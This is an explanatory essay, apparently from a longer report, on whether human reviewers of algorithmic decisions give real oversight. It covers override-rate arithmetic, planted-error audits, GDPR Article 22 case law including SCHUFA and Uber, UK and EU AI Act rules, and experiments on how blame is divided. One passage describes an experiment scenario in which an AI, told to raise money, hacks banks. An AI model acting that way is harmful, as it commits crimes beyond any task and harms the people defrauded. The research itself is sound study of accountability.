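Let e be the share of cases in which the algorithm is wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. (The earlier formula for whether review reduces errors called the last two c and w.) Then

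override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

Now compare careful reviewers who check an accurate algorithm with superficial reviewers who check a poor one, each with 100,000 cases.

| | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's error rate (e) | 1% | 10% |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 90% | 10% |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly changed (f) | 0.1% | 0% |
| Errors corrected | 900 | 1,000 |
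| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 99 | 0 |
| **Override rate** | **1.0%** | **1.0%** |
| Errors missed | 100 | 9,000 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 199 | 9,000 |

The careful and superficial reviewers both override about 1 percent of decisions, and so would someone who changed one file in a hundred at random without reading any. But the careful reviewers miss errors in 0.1 percent of all cases, and the superficial ones in 9 percent. After review, the agency with superficial reviewers makes about 45 times as many wrong decisions as the other.

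A high override rate doesn't prove careful work either. The more accurate bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the algorithm about as often as the less accurate ones. If an agency set a minimum override rate to prevent rubber-stamping, reviewers could meet it by changing correct outputs, which would raise f and make the decisions worse.

The rate becomes more useful in combination with an independent estimate of the algorithm's error rate. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the total number of outputs they change, so

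share of all cases with missed errors ≥ e − override rate

If an audit finds that the algorithm is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers change 1 percent, they must be missing errors in at least 9 percent. If the algorithm is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, the same override rate could mean that reviewers are catching every error. An override rate of zero means that reviewers corrected none of the algorithm's errors, if it made any.

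Comparing reviewers can also reveal a problem if the agency assigns files to them at random. Over many files, each reviewer then faces about the same error rate. If one changes 0.2 percent of outputs and another changes 8 percent, they must differ in how many errors they catch or how many correct outputs they change. The comparison doesn't show which reviewer is doing the better job.

### Planting known errors

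To find out how many errors reviewers catch, an agency can place files with known mistakes among the real ones. Twenty such files are enough to show a large difference, since the careful reviewers in the example would catch about 18 of the mistakes and the superficial ones about 2. Measuring how often reviewers make a correct output wrong takes far more files, because the careful reviewers do so only once in a thousand.

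The result of a test with planted errors depends largely on which errors the tester chooses. A misspelled name or an impossible date of birth tests whether the reviewer looked at the screen. To test a process like PxDx, an insurer could plant a claim with the wrong diagnosis code and a patient file that contains the right one. Doctors who never open the file would approve the denial, but so would conscientious doctors who have no access to it, and in that case the fault lies with the process.

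Planted errors can also change how reviewers work. Adding 50 of them to 1,000 files with ten real errors raises the share of wrong outputs from 1 percent to almost 6 percent. Reviewers who find more mistakes than usual may start checking more carefully, and those who suspect a test will. Spreading the planted files over several months reduces this problem but delays the result. The agency also has to stop the planted decisions from affecting a real person's benefits or bank account.

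Finally, the method needs cases with a clear right answer. An agency can plant a wrong income figure, but it is much harder to plant a wrong judgment about whether an asylum seeker's account is credible.

### Having someone else decide

For judgments of that kind, a second official can decide a random sample of the files without seeing the algorithm's output or the first reviewer's decision. Seeing the output could lead to automation bias, and people may hesitate to contradict a colleague. If the second official always decided correctly, a sample of 500 confirmed decisions would reveal about 45 errors by the superficial reviewers and probably none or one by the careful reviewers.

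Officials also disagree when neither has made a clear mistake. If two careful officials reach different results in 5 percent of cases, a sample of 500 will contain about 25 disagreements even if the review is excellent. An agency therefore needs to know how often two independent officials agree before it can interpret the result. It can also ask a third person to examine the disagreements, though this adds work to a method that already requires deciding each case twice.

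Two officials can also share a blind spot. Participants in the AlgoSoc workshop observed that the health care and welfare algorithms in its case studies had been built on the biased intuitions of the people who were supposed to check them. A second official from the same office would probably agree with both the algorithm and the first reviewer, and the agreement would look like confirmation. A reviewer from outside the agency who has access to other information provides a stronger test.

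### Checking the time and the outcomes

Review times are easy to record because the software can do it automatically. A very short time can rule out a thorough review, but a file may stay open while the reviewer does something else, so a long time doesn't prove that the review was thorough. Some files also need little time, for example when a payslip plainly shows that an income figure is right. Records of which documents the reviewer opened are more informative, although a reviewer may open a document without reading it.

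Average review times can be misleading too. Suppose a hiring manager spends ten minutes on each of the 100 applications with the highest scores and rejects the other 900 after one second each. Nine out of ten applicants get one second, but the average is about a minute per application, which may sound acceptable for a first selection. The agency or employer should therefore look at the whole distribution of review times, and separately at favourable and unfavourable decisions.

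How managers use the records also affects the review. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, according to ProPublica. The company could have used the same kind of data to spot reviews that were too quick, but a doctor who sees only a count of finished cases has a reason to speed up.

Outcomes can show whether a reviewer was right to override the algorithm. For example, later evidence may confirm that a claimant flagged for fraud but cleared by an official was honest. But judging the two agencies in the example only by their overrides would favour the wrong one. The superficial reviewers' overrides were all correct, compared with about 90 percent of the careful reviewers', because the superficial reviewers intervened only when the mistake was obvious. The 9,000 errors they missed are left out of this comparison because they were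 never overridden.

The agency therefore has to follow up confirmed decisions too, but for many of these the relevant outcome never occurs. Nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Successful appeals reveal some wrongful refusals, but if only one person in twenty appeals, most errors may stay hidden. People who appeal may also have unusually strong cases or, like van Terheyden, unusual expertise, so their success rate may not apply to everyone else.

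To find the cause of a poor result on any of these tests, an agency can change one working condition at a time for a randomly chosen group of reviewers and plant the same errors in everyone's cases. If reviewers catch more errors when they can open the full file, they lacked information. If they catch more only after the agency halves their daily quota, they lacked time. If they notice the errors in both situations but still confirm the output, the agency should ask what happens to reviewers who disagree with it.

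## When does the law count human involvement as real?

European data protection authorities count human involvement as real only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and has some actual influence on the results, so a signature alone isn't enough. Courts rarely have evidence as direct as a test with planted errors, so they have looked at how closely outcomes follow the algorithm and whether the organisation can show what its reviewers did.

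### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a housing benefit or an online loan can have such effects. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

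These duties all depend on the word "solely". If an employee takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR does. A lender whose software refuses loans can therefore either meet the article's conditions or try to avoid them by having an employee confirm each refusal. If that confirmation counts as human involvement, applicants whose refusals were rubber-stamped lose the Article 22 right to ask for human intervention, while those refused openly by software keep it.

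The European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

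The requirement to consider all the relevant data rules out reviewers who only recheck the algorithm's own inputs, however long they spend on it. "Actual influence" is harder to apply, because even a careful reviewer may change few decisions. A better test is whether the reviewer would change a wrong output, but the guidelines do not state this explicitly.

### A credit score that settles the loan

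The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

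The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the matter to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

The CJEU applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The second condition was met because SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. For the third, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

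Their reasoning was partly practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally lacks the information to do so. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one.

The CJEU treated the calculation of the score, in which no human takes part, as a decision in its own right. It did not examine what bank employees do with the score. An employee's signature on the refusal doesn't change the result if the bank relies on the score as heavily as the Wiesbaden court found. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on that court's description of how banks behave, so it could be different for a lender that relies on the score much less.

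The refusal rate is weak evidence of such habits for the same reason as the override rate. If the score is nearly always right, a bank whose employees check each applicant's income and debts may refuse as many low-scoring applicants as a bank whose employees never open the files. Only the second bank clearly draws strongly on the score, and a court would need evidence of how employees treat wrong scores to distinguish the two.

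### Uber's fraud team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did look at the human reviewers. On 4 April 2023 it gave three linked rulings on Uber and Ola ride-hailing drivers who wanted to know how the companies' algorithms had used their data. In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side.

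Uber argued that software only flagged possible fraud and that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, the team followed internal protocols and used its own knowledge and experience, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention".

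The appeal court reached the opposite conclusion about the same team. It held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023; a barrister there advised the drivers' lawyer). The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on their conversation. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated.

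This gave the drivers a right to an explanation. The companies objected that their fraud detection was a trade secret and that disclosure would help people evade it, but the court found withholding the information disproportionate given the effects on the workers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers in the deactivation case. The drivers in the Ola case had asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", among other things. According to Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms worked.

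The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence of what the team had done. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show the employees' review was more than a formality, but it did not establish that they ignored the files. A rule that two people must agree is weak evidence by itself, since both may confirm the same flag without looking further.

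Putting this burden on Uber also solved a problem for the drivers. The GDPR gives people a specific right to information about an algorithm's logic when a decision is solely automated. A company can refuse to give that information by claiming that a person was involved, and without it a driver can hardly show that the involvement was nominal. The GDPR's accountability principle, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, supports the appeal court's approach.

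In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over the automated deactivation of drivers' accounts. The case began with a complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reported that Uber would appeal. In a Reuters story that Euronext carried, Uber said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

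Even if Uber is right about the permanent deactivations, a later review cannot make the earlier suspension a human decision. A suspended driver loses income before anyone looks at the case. As in SCHUFA, an organisation can make an automated decision at an earlier step even if a person is involved at the last one.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify which kinds of case count, through regulations that Parliament must approve.

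The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation that automates a significant decision must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

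British organisations therefore have less to gain from a nominal reviewer than before, because they can automate many decisions openly. But they can still avoid providing the safeguards by claiming that a person was meaningfully involved. For decisions based on sensitive data, such a claim may also determine whether the decision is lawful.

The ICO, the regulator that examined recruitment tools, began consulting on new guidance on 31 March 2026. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new guidance is finished. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the standard for employers as active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026)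 refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The same Act sets a much weaker standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could reject any output but signs them all unread would therefore count as human involvement. The Home Office's immigration tool would also meet this standard, according to the department's own description, but the standard doesn't apply to it.

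The Act's police rules also affect when the human has to take part. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation, for example, the police may skip the usual safeguards, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never know about this review, so nobody outside the police may be able to question whether it was real.

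The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft by the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). But the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form in December 2026.

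### Oversight as a design requirement

The GDPR sets conditions for decisions made without human involvement, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

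The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

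Article 14 is mainly about what overseers are able to do. A bank could buy a system with a clear override function and train its staff to recognise automation bias, and the staff might still confirm every refusal within two seconds. The bank would have met much of the AI Act's standard, but its decisions would be solely automated under the 2018 guidelines. Conversely, an official with a badly designed system may still investigate a case thoroughly and change the result.

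The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the organisation acts on it, although there are exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate verification addresses the weakness in a rule like Uber's, which required two employees to agree but not to reach their views independently.

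### Legal tests and public reactions

The legal tests differ most from the public's reactions when a reviewer has authority but makes little effort. The table applies two of the tests to different reviewers. The classifications under the guidelines are interpretations, since no court has ruled on these exact cases.

| What the reviewer does | UK intelligence standard | 2018 guidelines on Article 22 | Public reaction in experiments |
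|---|---|---|---|
| Signs every file unread, but could change any output | Counts | Does not count | Not tested |
| Studies every file, but cannot influence the result | Does not count | Does not count | Not tested separately from lack of effort |
| Looks briefly at every file and can change the output | Counts | Depends on whether the reviewer considers the relevant data | About as fair as a thorough review, in court cases |
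| Analyses only some of the files, but could change any output | Counts | Probably counts only for the files analysed | Less fair than analysing every file |
| Checks every file carefully and rarely finds a mistake | Counts | Should count | Not tested |

The public's reaction matches the guidelines most closely when the reviewer analyses only some of the files. Article 22 protects each person individually, so a thorough review of one applicant's file does not protect another applicant whose file nobody opened. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants also considered such partial review less fair.

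The guidelines require an overseer to have both competence and the authority to change a decision, so someone without that authority would not count, however qualified they were. People who read that a professional is involved may assume the professional has both, as Waldman and Martin's participants may have done.

Public dissatisfaction is an unreliable way to find human review that exists in name only. People who are content with a brief review have little reason to complain, and those who suspect that the reviewer simply approved the algorithm's decision usually cannot see the records that would prove it. The Uber drivers had the support of the App Drivers and Couriers Union and still lost in the first court, which accepted Uber's description of its own review.

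## Who is blamed when a reviewed decision goes wrong?

People tend to blame the human reviewer when a decision goes wrong, and following the algorithm's advice does little to reduce that blame. It is less clear whether they also blame reviewers who could hardly have prevented the mistake, because experiments have rarely varied how much control the reviewer had.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people in automated systems can protect the technology by taking the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A person in a *moral crumple zone* is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. This can happen without anyone planning it.

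One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. In this type of Airbus, the pilots' controls send instructions to a computer, which moves the parts that steer the plane. Normally the computer overrides any instruction that would make the plane stall, meaning that it flies too slowly and with its nose too high to stay up. If the computer loses data it needs, the pilots take over and this protection ends. The crash happened in five steps:

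1. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost the protection against stalling.
2. A junior pilot pulled the stick back, which raised the nose and stalled the plane. Lowering the nose would have ended the stall.
3. The other pilot tried to take over. One pushed forward while the other pulled back, and the controls gave neither of them any physical sign of this.
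4. The nose rose so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to be the wrong one.
5. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators cited the sensors, the system's feedback, the pilots' training and the pilots' reactions. American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. They treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover officially counts as the pilot's failure.

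The pilots did make a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. She objects that the public account left out the people who had designed the controls and decided when to replace the sensors. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

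### From the cockpit to the case file

Wagner describes a similar mismatch in police searches of air passengers flagged by an algorithm. Formally, an officer decides whom to search, so the officer is personally liable for mistakes. When Wagner wrote in 2019, there was no framework for holding the software's developers liable for them. One of his seven criteria for quasi-automation is therefore how much liability the reviewer carries. He argues that the more liability reviewers carry, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there to take it.

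Heavy liability alone is weak evidence that a review is nominal, since surgeons are heavily liable and have real control. It becomes grounds for suspicion when the reviewer also lacks time, information or authority.

Blame may also work differently in an office than in a cockpit. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents. A wrongly refused benefit seldom makes the news, and the claimant may never learn who reviewed the file. The public may then blame the agency, but managers can see from the records who signed and may still question the reviewer.

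### How observers divide the blame

In early experiments, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*) asked people about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved, the 786 people in the first study blamed the second driver about equally whether it was a human (about 86 points) or a machine (about 82).

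In the same study, the result changed when the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it, which resembles an official confirming a wrong output. Participants then blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. As main driver, the machine received 68.0 points when another machine was supposed to correct it and 57.2 when a human was.

This supports one half of Elish's idea, that a human's presence protects the technology. It supports the other half less well, because people seem to blame the machine less rather than blame the human more. In another study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the difference in blame between human and machine disappeared.

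Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested a case closer to administrative review. A judge puts a repeat drunk driver on probation, and the driver kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend probation or prison, and the judge follows or rejects the advice. More than 2,700 Americans rated how much they blamed the judge. The researchers had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce the blame and rejecting it would increase it.

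Participants blamed the judge slightly more than a judge who decided alone, by about 9 percent of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and 6 percent when the judge rejected it. In a second study with a new sample, the algorithm made no significant difference to how much they blamed the judge. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Albright suggested that judges follow lenient recommendations because they might expect to share the blame. If they do expect this, they may be wrong that the public would blame them less.

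People who thought the judge had handed the decision over to the algorithm blamed the judge more. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that reviewers who obviously rubber-stamp a decision could be blamed more when it goes wrong. This judge had full authority to decide, though, so the blame isn't evidence of a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for an outcome they had little control over.

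### Reviewers who disagree with a correct algorithm

In a later experiment, people blamed radiologists much more for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases. The table compares the judge's case with one in which a radiologist misses bleeding in a patient's brain.

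| Case | Decided without AI | Agreed with a wrong AI | Rejected a correct AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge releases a dangerous driver: change in blame | – | +9% of the scale; no significant change in the second study | +6% of the scale; no significant change in the second study |
| Radiologist misses a brain bleed: jurors siding with the patient | 56% | 50% | Almost 75% |

The tasks may explain the difference. If the AI found the bleed, the scan must have shown something, which is evidence that a careful radiologist would have seen it too. An AI's recommendation of prison doesn't show in the same way that the judge should have foreseen the accident. Administrative review includes both kinds of task. An official who ignores a correct warning about a forged payslip is like the radiologist, while one who believes an asylum seeker's account is more like the judge.

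Jurors were also more lenient towards the radiologist when they knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient without this information, but only a third did with it.

The radiologist's working method also affected blame. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that researchers told 282 new participants that the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had found no bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's warning already on the screen, almost 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The share was only 53 percent when the radiologist had looked twice, once before seeing the warning and once after. Participants judged the radiologist less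 harshly after the more thorough review, even though it ended in the same mistake. But the two versions differed in both the number of looks and their order, so it isn't clear which of these mattered to participants. In Chen and colleagues' court experiments, by contrast, the thoroughness of the review made no difference to perceived fairness. Thoroughness may matter more to people once they know that someone has been harmed.

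Doctors who follow an algorithm are safest from blame when its advice is the conventional choice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, 1,202 American adults gave an average of 5.45 to the doctor who accepted it and 4.74 to the one who rejected it. Among 248 German doctors, the averages were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, neither group's ratings differed significantly between the doctor who accepted it and the one who rejected it.

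Reviewers who know this have a reason to agree with the algorithm even when they doubt it. One of the radiology researchers warned that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing with it, which leads to unnecessary follow-up tests. Similarly, an agency official might confirm a doubtful fraud finding because clearing a real fraudster would look worse.

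### Where blame for the machine goes

A court can't order software to pay damages, so any blame that people give the software has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that blame goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases of harm involving generative AI and divide the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. About 36 percent had initially given the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

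One participant's answers about a leaked manuscript show how the researchers measured the shift:

| Share of the fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This participant moved blame to the victim and the user and reduced the company's share. Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 73 percent moved at least part of it away from the company. But much of this was rescaling. Where proportional growth could be calculated, only 27 percent of answers gave the victim or user more blame than it would have produced.

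The lower figure is better evidence of a moral crumple zone, because people who keep everyone's relative share the same aren't singling anybody out. The users in these cases were also giving instructions to an AI, rather than checking its decisions as an official would. An official who signs a decision does more to put it into effect, and may be blamed more as a result. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI told a person to raise money and the person chose to do it by hacking banks, or the roles were reversed. Participants put more of the blame on whoever did the hacking, human or AI. However, hacking is a deliberate crime, so the result may not apply to an official who signs a bad decision by mistake.

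None of these experiments tests the central claim about nominal reviewers. To test it, researchers would need to have two groups read about the same wrong decision, telling one group that the official had an hour and the full file, and the other that the official had 12 seconds and only the algorithm's output. If people blamed both officials equally, they would be ignoring the hurried official's lack of control. If they blamed the hurried official less, moral crumple zones would depend on the public not knowing about reviewers' working conditions.

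### Why more involvement can blur responsibility

Giving the human a larger role seems an obvious remedy, but Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that it makes responsibility harder to assign. They use an idea from the theory of computation, in which a program can put questions to an outside source called an oracle. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as real only if the answer can change the program's result, beyond simply stopping it. This gives three arrangements:

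- In *trivial monitoring*, the program asks no real questions. The person can only stop it or let it continue, such as an official who can block an automatic refusal but not replace it with another decision.
- In *endpoint action*, the program asks one real question at the end, and the answer becomes the result. An official might choose between refusing, approving and investigating a claim.
- In *involved interaction*, the program asks more than one real question, with no fixed limit, and uses the answers as it continues. An official might say whether a payment was a one-off, see the new calculation, and then answer a question about the claimant's rent.

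Involved interaction makes a decision easier to explain because each question shows the official something about what the program is doing. But the official's answers also affect the program's later steps, which in turn affect what it asks next. After a mistake, it may be impossible to say which step mattered most, even with a complete record. The human's part is easy to identify when the official makes a single decision at the end. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

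Their definitions don't prove that it is. Suppose an official wrongly records a gift as regular income, the program wrongly assumes that this income will continue all year, and the result is a refusal. If the agency can rerun the program, it can correct one mistake at a time and check whether the refusal still happens. If either correction alone would have prevented it, both mistakes were necessary, and the official and the program's developers share the responsibility. This test is difficult if the program gives different answers each time, or if the official would have answered later questions differently. The trade-off is therefore a practical problem that good records can reduce.

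Even when the human's part is easy to identify, it can be unfair to put all the blame on that person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues class the employee at the wheel as a trivial monitor. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's software had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, so she was not blameless. But according to Chiodo and colleagues, she bore the legal liability and the company did not, despite its poor safety culture.

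For cases where nobody can separate the contributions, they point to British rulings on workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, without proof of whose asbestos had caused the disease. A court could similarly divide liability for a wrong decision according to how much the agency, the developer and the reviewer had each added to the risk.

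### Does a signature help because someone can answer for it?

People may prefer signed decisions partly because they believe a human can be held responsible, but the evidence for this is thin. Henning and Langenbach's refusal letters allow a rough test. Giving individual reasons closed about two-thirds of the gap between signed and automated letters, even though the automated letter still named nobody who could answer for the decision. Reasons should not have had such a large effect if people mainly wanted someone to hold responsible. However, some readers may have felt that the authority was answering for the decision by explaining it.

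Even if a named signer makes people more willing to accept a decision, naming an official who cannot change it gives them someone to be angry with but no remedy.

### When a reviewer deserves the blame

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it and understood enough about the situation. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) examined whether people who oversee a machine feel less responsible when they have less choice. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone and chose how to respond to ten emergencies. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI made one, two, four or all six available. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

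Participants with only one available action felt significantly less responsible than those with more, even though they could also refuse to act. Those with two, four or six actions did not detectably differ from one another. The forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments similarly cared whether they had some control, but not how much. An organisation could exploit this by adding a useless second option. Faas and colleagues argue that such a pseudo-choice cannot make an overseer morally responsible, even if the overseer feels responsible.

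Some professionals expect to take the blame. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault, because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system. Blaming the doctor is reasonable if the doctor can examine the patient and overrule the machine, but it is much less reasonable to blame an official who has a few seconds per file and no access to other information.

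Wagner likewise argues that liability should increase with control, so that people with little control do not have to carry much of it. Freeing all reviewers from responsibility would be a mistake, because an official with the time, information and authority to correct an error would have less reason to look for it, and the person harmed would have one fewer party to hold to account.

Even a reviewer with little control over the outcome can be responsible for what they attest to by signing. If Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the files, as ProPublica reported, each could have known that no real review had taken place. They share responsibility with the company that designed the process, though a doctor who objected and had no realistic way to refuse deserves less blame.

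European aviation rules offer a way to hold people responsible without punishing every mistake. Wagner cites a 2014 EU regulation that calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions that match their training and experience, but gross negligence and deliberate violations remain unacceptable. The same approach in administrative review would protect an official who examined a file properly but wrongly overrode the algorithm, but not one who had time to read the file and signed it unread. Reviewers would then no longer be safer just for agreeing with the algorithm.

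## Is it wrong to gain legitimacy from a nominal reviewer?

Gaining legitimacy from a nominal reviewer is usually wrong if people accept decisions because they overestimate what the reviewer does. They may give up complaints they could have won, and voters may tolerate a system they would otherwise have questioned. There are reasonable arguments for keeping a reviewer who does little, but they mostly support one whose limits the organisation makes public.

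### Being in the loop and appearing to be

People debating human review usually ask whether a person takes part in a decision. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, also ask whether a person appears to take part. They count someone as in the loop only if that person meaningfully influences particular cases, a stricter definition than Crootof and colleagues'. Combining the two questions gives four possibilities.

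| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk delivers a decision that the clerk cannot change |
| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation: workers secretly type up receipts for an app that supposedly reads them | Full automation: a lottery |

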